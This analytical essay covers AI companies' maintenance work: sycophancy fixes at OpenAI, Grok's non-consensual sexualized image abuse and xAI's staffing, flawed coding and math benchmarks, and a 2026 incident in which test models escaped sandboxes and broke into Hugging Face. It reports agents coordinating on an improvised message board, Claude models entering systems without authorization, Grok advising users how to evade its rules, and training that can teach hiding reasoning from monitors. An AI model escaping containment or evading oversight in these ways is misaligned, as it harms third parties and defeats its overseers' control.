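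OpenAI eventually funded this repair. In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, told colleagues what his team was doing to protect vulnerable users. GPT-5 followed in August, and an October update was meant to recognize distress better. A comparison by Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. In August a family sued OpenAI over their son's death. The threat of lawsuits and bad publicity probably helped motivate the repair, but Heidecke's work had begun before that suit. Revenue can't be the whole explanation, because some users found the safer model cold and disliked it.

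The commercial pressure soon returned. In October Turley declared a "code orange", the level below red, and wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. That month Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems. Customers can now choose a friendlier personality, which is reasonable, since most people come to no harm from a warm chatbot. But the staff who kept sycophancy down now had to do so while the company pursued a target that sycophancy would help it reach.

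OpenAI is automating the upkeep it can measure most easily. It wrote in October 2026 that its engineers now use a fast mode of its coding agent, Codex, by default when something breaks. In November OpenAI (2026) described a "Performance Factory", in which agents investigate slowdowns in ChatGPT. When an alert about speed or availability goes off, an agent looks for the cause and proposes a fix, an engineer reviews it, and another agent checks whether performance has recovered. *OpenAI Built a 'Performance Factory' Where Codex Agents Fix ChatGPT Slowdowns* (Faisal, 2026) reports 1,700 cases investigated and 600 root causes found, and says OpenAI considered the old manual approach "unsustainable". These are the company's own figures, from a post that also advertises Codex. The method works for slowdowns because engineers can compare ChatGPT's speed with last week's to tell when it has recovered.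 To do the same for flattery, OpenAI would first have to agree on a measure and a normal level, and its release process had neither in April 2025.

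## Enforcing usage rules: Grok's image abuse and xAI's safety staff

Sycophancy annoyed some ChatGPT users, but policy enforcement mostly protects people who don't subscribe. If labs fund upkeep where it protects revenue, we would expect them to underfund enforcement first. The most prominent case involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Around New Year 2026, users of Musk's social network X had Grok turn photographs of real people into sexualized images without the consent of the people pictured.

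### How enforcement works

Enforcement starts with a written rule. Gold reports in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’* that xAI's acceptable use policy bars users from showing a person's likeness "in a pornographic manner" and from sexualizing children. Reviewers can't apply a rule that short, because it doesn't settle whether an image of someone in a bikini breaks it. Policy staff therefore write longer guidance with examples, and engineers turn it into rules a program can check, such as "refuse any edit that leaves a real person wearing less than in the original photo".

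Next, automated checks can examine the request and the uploaded photo before the model draws anything, and the finished picture before anyone sees it. Platforms have long found child sexual abuse material by matching uploads against a database of known illegal images. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin in the Washington Post, reports that X usually did this too. But a newly edited photo isn't in any database, so catching it takes a classifier that can judge new pictures. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold that labs can build a guardrail that scans a photo for a child and makes the model more cautious when there is one. The guardrail slows down responses, uses more computation and sometimes blocks harmless requests, probably including some from a swimwear shop editing its own catalogue.

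Human reviewers handle the cases that software can't decide and complaints from the people in the pictures. When they confirm a violation, the company can remove the image, suspend the account or go to the police. It can also sue, as xAI did in July 2026, when it accused a user of turning ordinary photographs into child sexual abuse material (Maruf, in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*). Engineers also learn where the classifier goes wrong from successful appeals against suspensions.

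Like the fraudsters who used Wren, users who hit a block look for a way around it. They reword the request, split it into innocent-looking steps or try another app from the same company, so the staff have to revise the rules and classifiers again. In November 2026 X's safety account said it would keep testing and adjusting its protections as abusers changed tactics (Chen, 2026, *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*). The work would continue even if abusers never adapted, because new features allow uses that the old safeguards don't cover and because the law changes. The European Union's ban on AI tools that undress people, for example, took effect in December 2026.

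### Eleven days on X

Grok had been making such images for months. One person who worked on its image generator told the Post that requests to "undress" someone had been frequent since spring 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time. In August, fifteen groups asked regulators to investigate Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video tool. It was then a separate app that made it somewhat harder to use real photos, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026). In December, xAI built its editing tools into X. Anyone with an account could then tag Grok under a stranger's photo and ask for a change, and Grok would post the result publicly.

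The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualized images between December 29 and January 8, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* gives a lower figure of at least 1.8 million, but that figure covers only images of women over nine days. Another nonprofit, AI Forensics, examined over 20,000 random Grok images from the last week of December. Of the images that showed people, 53 percent showed someone in minimal clothing such as underwear or a bikini.

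These numbers are rough. AI Forensics used a Google model to judge age (Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*), and a model will misjudge some people near 18. "Sexualized" is also a wider category than "illegal". Musk said in January that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok (Anews' *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026)). Even if that is true, it doesn't contradict the estimate of 23,000, because a picture can sexualize a child without nudity.

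Reviewers could not have kept up with this volume. Three million images in 11 days is about 270,000 a day, and checking each for ten seconds would occupy about 95 people working eight-hour shifts, even if software had already filtered out every harmless picture. Grok would also have published the images before anyone reviewed them. Only a check before publication could have prevented most of the harm, and building one takes a few engineers and permission to block requests.

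### Who was there to stop it

According to two people who spoke to the Post, xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, while similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. This is the most quoted figure in the case, but the team's job was to prevent major harms such as users building cyberweapons, so the figure doesn't show how many people were working on images. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) makes the shortage look dramatic by comparing the team's size with Grok's estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

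Much of the responsibility for images lay with X, which had been cutting staff. Gold cites a November 2025 report in The Information that X had laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety, the industry's name for enforcing a platform's rules. Thorn, an organization whose tools help companies find child sexual abuse material, told CNN that it no longer worked directly with X.

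X's remaining safety staff had little or no control over what Grok posted, according to Gold's sources. The Post's sources said that these staff repeatedly warned management that the tools could produce illegal images, and struggled to find out which xAI team to contact. The problem was publicly known, since a complaint about Grok in June had drawn more than 27 million views. Articulation work was missing, because nobody had the job of passing warnings from X's safety staff to the engineers who could change Grok.

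In early December three senior people announced that they were leaving xAI: Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led safety work on the later stages of training; and Alex Chen, who led work on the model's personality and behaviour. Around the same time, one source told Gold, Musk met staff and "was really unhappy" about restrictions on the image generator. xAI lost its head of product safety just as it gave everyone on X access to the tool. Neither report gives the three people's reasons for leaving, so a connection with the meeting is only a guess.

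### The company's response and the regulators'

On January 1 an xAI employee replied to a complaint on X that the team was looking into tighter guardrails. X first restricted the feature on January 8, limiting image generation to subscribers. The Nation (2026) pointed out that the tool was still available on Grok's own website and app, and that X was now selling it as part of an $8 monthly subscription. In mid-January X's safety account announced that Grok on X would no longer edit photos of real people into revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers.

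That block was incomplete, and the Post found that Americans could still make such images in the Grok app. In February, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualized images even when users said the people shown had not consented, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*. The company says it acted promptly to tighten protections when it learned of the misuse.

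Regulators moved quickly at first. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on January 5 and a week later opened a formal investigation that could lead to fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop, and the European Commission opened its own case. According to the Michigan Attorney General (2026), a group of American attorneys general demanded that xAI delete the images, act against the users who made them and let X users decide whether Grok may edit their content.

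Decisions have taken much longer. In October, Ofcom was still considering whether X had broken the law, and the Commission's case was still open in December. Virginia, Oregon and New Mexico sued in late November and early December. Whether the companies broke the law is still in dispute.

Ofcom got some changes without a ruling. Its investigation found that some accounts could access pornography on X without proving their age, and X fixed this. Ofcom had no power to investigate images made in the standalone Grok service, because British law doesn't fully cover chatbots, but the company added restrictions there anyway.

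Ofcom and X have also agreed on a numerical standard for enforcement work, which is rare. It covers suspected illegal hate and terror posts, not sexual images. X promised in May that it would review posts within 24 hours on average, and at least 85 percent within 48 hours, when British users report them through a dedicated tool. X met both targets in its first quarterly report, but Ofcom still doubts that it takes down illegal posts effectively. Reviewers could meet the targets without removing anything, so an enforcement standard needs to check accuracy as well as speed.

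### Too few staff, looser rules or an early launch?

Reporters and plaintiffs have blamed the Grok images on a shortage of safety staff, a deliberate choice of looser rules, and a launch before the safeguards were ready. All three explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies. Hiring reviewers, for example, would do little about a chief executive who wants fewer restrictions.

A staff shortage explains Grok's continued failures after the flood of edited images better than it explains the flood itself. The evidence for a shortage is the tiny safety team, the layoffs at X and the three departures. After the scandal xAI also advertised several safety jobs, including one for building models that detect abuse, which suggests that it thought it needed more people. But understaffed teams usually miss problems, and X's safety staff warned about this one in advance. The company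 also blocked the edits on X within about two weeks of the start of the flood, too soon to have hired many people. A block needs constant testing against new wording and on every app, and Grok's kept failing. Investigators for Virginia's attorney general reported that Grok applied its rules inconsistently and sometimes advised users how to get around them.

There is more evidence that Musk wanted looser rules. In spring 2025 xAI asked employees who trained Grok to sign a waiver, obtained by the Post, accepting exposure to sexual content. Staff had previously been told to skip sexual material so that Grok wouldn't learn to make it, but by summer at least one person working on images was told that labelling AI nudes was fine. Musk promoted a new measure, "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to Grok. One former employee told The Verge that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship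 (The Decoder). Many of these sources are anonymous, but they spoke to several news organizations, and Musk has publicly praised Grok's "spicy mode".

However, a company can allow adult content without allowing users to undress strangers. Musk said that Grok would permit nudity only of imaginary adults, and xAI's own rules forbade pornographic images of real people. There is strong evidence that he wanted more sexual content, but weaker evidence that anyone decided to permit abuse of real people. Virginia alleges in its complaint that the companies did decide this, though it has yet to prove it in court. The complaint describes the companies' "weak safeguards" as "not a failure but a feature", as quoted in The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026).

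X's own documents support the early-launch explanation. Large platforms in the EU must assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, and that in one of them X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The European Commission is investigating whether X failed to submit a separate assessment before it added Grok's features. X may have done internal work that the reports omit. But xAI took a tool that already had a known problem, made it easier to use on real photos and connected it to a social network whose filters weren't designed for new images.

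The preference for looser rules probably matters most, because it would explain why warnings had so little effect and why xAI first restricted the feature to paying users instead of switching it off. It would also explain the early launch, since a manager who sees safeguards as censorship has little reason to wait for them. The scandal also did not obviously drive users away. Worldwide downloads of the Grok app were 72 percent higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December. The increase may have had other causes, such as a new model, but it gave the company little commercial reason to act quickly.

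### What xAI's fall in the Safety Index measures

In July 2026 xAI fell from fourth to seventh of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), and from a D to an F. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI. Seven outside experts graded each company on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. xAI got an F for current harms, which covers safety benchmarks, privacy and, for the first time, the handling of major incidents. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so the effect of the Grok images on the result is unknown.

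The grade is a better guide than the rank, because Meta's improvement accounts for one of the three places xAI lost, and the two Chinese companies just above xAI lead it by less than a quarter of a grade point. The institute also says there is "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, which fits the Post's figure but partly reflects a lack of information from the company. The experts relied largely on public documents and a survey that included questions about safety teams, and xAI didn't return the survey (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*).

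The index contains little information about upkeep, even for companies that did answer. Most of its indicators concern tests for dangerous abilities, written frameworks, governance and public commitments. None measures how many people review abuse reports or how long victims wait for a response.

### Enforcement at OpenAI and Anthropic

Ryan Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice-president for product policy and led the team that wrote rules and safeguards for the use of its products. She told colleagues she opposed a plan to allow adult content in ChatGPT, according to Futurism, which cites the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. It told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she calls "absolutely false" (The Currency). The company says her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

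Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right. If she did lose her job over adult mode, the case would be evidence about authority, like Musk's resistance to restrictions on Grok. Under either account, it isn't evidence about staffing, because the dispute was about what the rules should allow and the published reports don't claim that her team lacked people. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic a month later isn't evidence about staffing either.

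Anthropic publishes reports on how it enforces its usage rules. An August 2025 threat intelligence report describes a criminal who used Anthropic's coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a classifier to detect that kind of activity and shared technical details with the authorities. In November 2025 it reported a spying campaign that had tried to break into about thirty targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its staff spent ten days determining the campaign's extent and used Claude heavily to analyse the data. The company also publishes the number of banned accounts and appeals.

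The reports show that Anthropic has investigators who can follow a complicated case for days, and that it turns what they learn into new safeguards. They don't include the number of investigators, the size of the backlog or how long misuse usually goes undetected. Anthropic also chooses which cases to publish, and it can only publish those it caught. OpenAI's regular reports on malicious use, which the Future of Life Institute praises, have the same bias. Counts of banned accounts are also hard to interpret, because they rise both when abuse grows and when detection improves.

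Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing each quarter how many flagged conversations its staff never reviewed, since that number would rise if the team were too small. xAI could publish the same figure for reports about Grok, but in January 2026 it answered CNN's questions with an automated email that read "Legacy Media Lies."

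## Keeping tests usable: the retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Evaluation refresh is the kind of upkeep with the best public record, because several organizations have audited the tests that measure AI models and published the number of faults. By contrast, nobody outside xAI or Anthropic knows how many abuse reports go unread. Auditors have found serious faults in three of the best-known sets of test questions, at rates from 16 to 42 percent.

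### How a test wears out

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers, and it can lose its value without anyone changing it. One cause is contamination, where a model has seen the questions or answers during training. A test on a public website will probably end up in labs' training data. Another cause is that scores approach the maximum. If every leading model gets 95 percent, the results no longer show which is best.

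Faulty questions also matter more as scores rise. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong for 50 of them. When the best model scores 40 percent, it fails 600 questions, and errors in the key cause about one in twelve of those failures. When the best model scores 90 percent, they cause half. A researcher who studies those failures to see what the model still can't do will spend half the time on mistakes in the test.

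Leaked answers can inflate a model's score, and marking that rejects correct answers can lower it. A score that is too low can make a model seem less dangerous than it is, which matters when a lab uses the test to decide what safeguards the model needs.

### Five hundred screened problems

SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair software. The SWE-bench website lists 2,294 problems in the original set. Each began as a real report from one of 12 public Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and propose changes. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the repair. A program then runs checks, which the model never sees, to test whether the fault is gone and everything else still works.

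The projects' programmers had written those checks to confirm one particular repair, so a different but correct repair could fail. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives the example of a report that a software library ignored one of its own settings. The check required a warning message with the exact wording the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't read.

OpenAI used SWE-bench to help judge how well its models could act on their own, one of the risks in its Preparedness Framework. It had 93 developers examine 1,699 of the problems, three to each problem, and dropped any that at least one of the three thought seriously flawed, which removed 68.3 percent. In August 2024 OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators published 500 of the remaining problems as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2 percent on the new set and 16 percent on the original.

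OpenAI warned at the time that models had probably seen these problems in training. It also credited Tao Lin with first pointing out many of the faults in the original SWE-bench.

### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 the labs routinely reported their scores on SWE-bench Verified. Progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures reflected limits of the models or flaws in the test. It published its findings on February 23 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

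The auditors examined the 138 problems, 27.6 percent of the set, that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified any fault they reported. The auditors judged about 82 of the problems (59.4 percent) faulty. In about 49, the checks demanded details that the description never mentioned, such as a function with a particular name. In another 26, the checks covered features that nobody had asked for, and about seven had other faults.

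Those 82 problems are 16 percent of the 500, and that round of auditing left out 362 problems. Few of the 362 can be impossible, because o3 solved them reliably. But some may have tests so loose that they accept bad solutions. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed solutions that had passed the tests and would have rejected many of them. The true share of faulty problems is therefore probably above 16 percent.

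If all 82 problems were impossible, a model with no inside knowledge could score at most 83.6 percent. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned the later version of the software in which the programmers had added the setting that the checks required.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. Each model could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI gave examples but no count, so the experiment shows that answers had leaked into all three models but not how much this raised their scores.

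In an earlier review for the research group Epoch AI, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) rated the risk of contamination high but estimated that only 5 to 10 percent of the problems were faulty. They examined 40 of the 85 problems that five leading systems all failed and found 14 invalid, or 35 percent, compared with OpenAI's 59 percent. The samples differed, but OpenAI also had far more people review each problem, and closer review usually finds more faults.

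OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other labs to do the same, but nobody can really withdraw a public test, and it was still on the SWE-bench website months later. Epoch AI still runs it and labels it "Flawed". Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also records years of small repairs. SWE-bench's developers fixed many problems that wouldn't run properly, and Epoch leaves out 16 that still fail on its computers. Labs had left out different problems, so OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489.

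### The recommended replacement had more faults

OpenAI recommended that labs switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test made by the company Scale AI, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI had checked the new test for leaked answers and found fewer than in SWE-bench Verified, but it hadn't yet audited the tasks. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, put the test on its public dashboard, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains.

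In July 2026 OpenAI did so, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final judgement, confirming 200 as broken. Engineers also reviewed the same tasks, five to each, and judged 249 broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 percent of the whole set, or roughly 220 tasks. The faults were much the same as in SWE-bench Verified because Scale AI had also built its tasks from the history of real software projects.

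The scores were already suspicious. The best pass rate had climbed from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 249 of the 731 tasks were broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks could score at most 66 percent. The leading model would have had to pass at least 105 broken tasks, through loose checks, lucky guesses or answers it already had. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had dropped the test after it found some models copying solutions from the projects' stored history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

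OpenAI could have learned some of this sooner. The day after it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, objected to the choice. A commenter who had audited the whole set estimated that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable, and said that a report to the test's maintainers had gone unanswered.

### Repairing FrontierMath

Epoch AI repaired its own test, FrontierMath, instead of dropping it. It contains very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote for the test, and Epoch keeps nearly all of them secret.

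*Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that Epoch AI knew of errors in only 2 percent of FrontierMath problems and assumed 10 percent to be cautious. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the results, the final figure was 42 percent. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

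All the scores went up in the new version, but the order of the models hardly changed (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The old version had therefore ranked the models roughly correctly but understated how much mathematics AI could do.

Keeping the problems secret guards against leaks but leaves few people able to spot mistakes. Mistakes can last a while even in public problems. One of the first example problems that Epoch published contained a formula that made no sense, and apparently nobody told its author until a reader did (*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*).

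### Too few long tasks at METR

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. METR has the model attempt every task, plots its success rate against human time and finds where the fitted curve crosses 50 percent. If a model succeeds at almost everything, that point lies beyond most of the tasks, and the result is largely a guess. Since May 2026, the chart in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

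METR had already done one large overhaul of the suite, which its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes. In January it removed 15 of the 170 tasks, changed 53 and added 73, for a total of 228. It usually removed or changed a task because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could pass by a trick. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. The range for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was therefore wide, from 170 to 729 minutes around a best estimate of 320.

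Repairing a test also changes past results. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 percent on the new suite, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured, partly because labs no longer offered some of the old ones.

Outsiders have helped with the statistics. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. He recommends such checks whenever a suite grows to include longer tasks.

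As models improve, measuring them requires longer tasks, which take more work to make. Timing three people on each of 30 half-hour tasks takes 45 hours. If the tasks take 20 hours each, the timing takes 1,800 hours, or about a year of one person's time, not counting the work of writing and debugging them. The LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that fewer people can finish such tasks at all.

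METR was already building longer tasks when it published its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on November 20, 2026. It includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review. METR also asked AI models to design new evaluations, but its staff judged none useful. AI can help find faults in a test, as it did for OpenAI and Epoch, but METR still needs people to write good tests.

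### Who pays, and how long faults last

OpenAI provides much of the money. It organized the screening of SWE-bench and both audits, and it commissioned the first 300 FrontierMath problems. It owns those problems and can see all but 50 of the solutions. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* admitted this after contributors complained that they hadn't known. This is awkward because the test ranks OpenAI against its competitors. The repair doesn't seem to have favoured OpenAI, though, since an Anthropic model led the corrected version.

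METR and Epoch do much of the rest with small staffs. METR says its capacity is limited and it may skip some models. One evaluation usually takes at least a week or two, longer than some testers had with an OpenAI model in 2025. Other work comes from people with no budget for it. Brand and Denain were graduate students, and the forum auditor seems to have worked alone.

| Test | In use from | Faults published | Delay | Extent |
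|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | August 2024 | 10 months | 68% of 1,699 problems dropped in a strict screening |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | February 2026 | 18 months | At least 16% of 500 |
| SWE-bench Pro | February 2026 (OpenAI's recommendation) | July 2026 | 5 months | About 30% of 731 |
| FrontierMath | November 2024 | May 2026 | 18 months | 42% of 350 |
| METR's suite | March 2025 | January 2026 | 10 months | 40% of 170 tasks changed or removed, some only to correct the human time |

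Lack of money doesn't explain the delays at OpenAI. Its three reviews needed roughly 5,100, 830 and 1,430 judgements. At an hour each, which is a guess, they would take one person about four years, a tiny expense for a company of its size. OpenAI re-examined SWE-bench Verified because scores had stalled, and nobody there seems to have had the job of checking it sooner. Hutchinson and colleagues recommend a plan for every dataset, with a named maintainer and a funder, which would have covered that job.

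Auditing a test only after scores stall also misses faults that raise scores. When a check accepts sloppy work, the higher scores look like progress, much as flattery looked like success in ChatGPT's usage figures when OpenAI had no test for it. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, the engineers named loose checks as the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, while the AI agents did so in only 4.1 percent. An auditor who relies on the agents alone will miss many of these faults.

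Part of the delay has an innocent explanation, because a broken task doesn't stand out while models fail most tasks. OpenAI also says AI tools have recently made faults much easier to find, and both mid-2026 audits depended on such tools. But the February audit relied on people, and OpenAI could have paid for the same kind of review in 2025.

### Credit for new tests and repaired ones

Gabor, in *Every Benchmark is Broken*, describes how makers of a new benchmark list its predecessor's faults and then assure readers that their own is sound. Outside researchers also found faults in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions with $500,000 in prizes. After its release, they judged that about 30 percent of its chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

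Maintainers seem to do better when their work looks like a new product. SWE-bench Verified was a repair of an existing benchmark, but OpenAI released it as a separate one, and it became better known than the original. Tao Lin, who had found many of the faults, is listed in the acknowledgements and not as an author. Epoch announced the corrected FrontierMath in a newsletter, among several other items, but gave a new set of problems its own launch in September (Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*). The evidence is thin, and nobody seems to have measured whether people who repair tests get fewer citations or promotions than people who invent them.

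### When replacement is better

Replacing a worn-out test is often the right choice, because engineers can fix only one of the three ways a test wears out. They can correct a bad answer key, but they can't remove leaked answers from a model that has learned them or make easy questions hard.

Paying to repair SWE-bench Verified would have left OpenAI with a test that was nearly at its ceiling and whose answers were still public. The best model passed about 404 of the 500 problems. If OpenAI had deleted the 82 faulty ones, that model's score would have risen to 97 percent if it had passed none of them, or 89 percent if it had passed 31, as GPT-5.2 did. The repaired FrontierMath had a similar problem, since the leading model scored 88 percent on its hardest tier on the day it came out, which leaves about five problems unsolved.

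SWE-bench Pro shows that a replacement test is not necessarily better. Scale AI built it with a method similar to the one behind SWE-bench Verified, and it had similar faults. OpenAI recommended it before auditing its tasks. Scores on a new test also can't be compared with earlier results unless someone reruns the older models.

Whether to repair a benchmark or retire it depends largely on whether its answers are still secret. FrontierMath's answers were mostly secret, so Epoch could correct them and keep a record going back to 2024. The answers to SWE-bench Verified had been public from the beginning, so OpenAI was right to drop it. Auditing a few dozen tasks from SWE-bench Pro first would have cost less. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a random sample of 40 will include about 12 broken ones, and the chance that it includes none is less than one in a million.

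## Moving staff to upkeep after a failure: Anthropic and OpenAI in summer 2026

Epoch AI and OpenAI audited their tests because faulty questions distort scores. In July 2026, the harm went beyond distorted scores when a set of tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved contributed to a break-in at another company. OpenAI and Anthropic then stopped some of their work on new models and moved staff and compute to the systems that contain and monitor models during tests. This work is upkeep in the sense that it keeps tests in working order, although most of the models involved were not yet on sale. Unlike the "code red" of 2025, the shift delayed the training of new models.

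OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It ran the models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet, and switched off the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The models escaped, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to their tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff noticed suspicious activity on July 19, connected it to the attack the next day and told the public on July 21.

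Anthropic then investigated its own tests and reported on July 30 that Claude models had entered real computer systems without authorization in three cases. A misconfigured test environment at a third party had a live internet connection, although Claude had been told there was none. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorized actions in the institute's tests, where its internet access was intentional.

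### Gaps in monitoring and test systems

OpenAI already had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. They covered many of its large training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the tests in which the incident began. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. It now says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

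The test itself also needed attention. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 percent. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. OpenAI concedes that some tasks may have no known solution, and its agents rarely gave up. Deleting every unsolved task would be a mistake because these tasks show when a new model has improved, but a maintainer could have checked which ones were possible. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to make this check before they begin.

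OpenAI also handled its warnings badly. One of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. On June 27 an alert led responders to similar activity, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. When the agents' activity crashed an internal service on July 4, engineers rebuilt it, withdrew a login that many separate runs had shared, and resumed hacking tests on July 7. By July 8 the agents had found another way out. OpenAI says that the leaders of incident response in early July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. Over six weeks, several groups had each seen part of the problem, but apparently nobody had the job of putting the parts together. X had also lacked this articulation work before the Grok images. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*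 (2026) led with OpenAI's missed warnings.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the correct configuration of the test environment. It watched some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Anthropic had not looked for break-ins until OpenAI publicly disclosed its own failure on July 21. That disclosure prompted a search, and Anthropic reported the three break-ins just nine days later.

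### Anthropic's engineers moved in April

Anthropic's best-known measure, moving 150 product engineers to security, came before these incidents. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the move as part of the company's response to them, but Anthropic's post dates it to early April, nearly four months before the company disclosed the break-ins.

Anthropic's security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that existing access controls and monitoring couldn't handle. The company gave security priority over other work, including research where necessary. Roughly 150 product engineers switched to security, reliability and privacy, and researchers rotated out of pretraining and reinforcement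 learning to work on safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

Anthropic doesn't say what share of its staff this was. If all 150 engineers stayed for 11 weeks, from early April to late June, they put in about 32 person-years of work. They would be 15 percent of the product engineering staff if it numbered 1,000, or 30 percent if it numbered 500, though both totals are guesses. Much of their work was ordinary preventive maintenance, such as cutting the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems, retiring old configurations and blocking outgoing internet traffic by default.

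A second effort that spring dealt with training environments, the automatically scored practice tasks on which a model learns. A faulty environment can reward cheating. Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them, and faults were appearing faster than staff could fix them. Anthropic also found that some training runs had accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its thinking from monitors.

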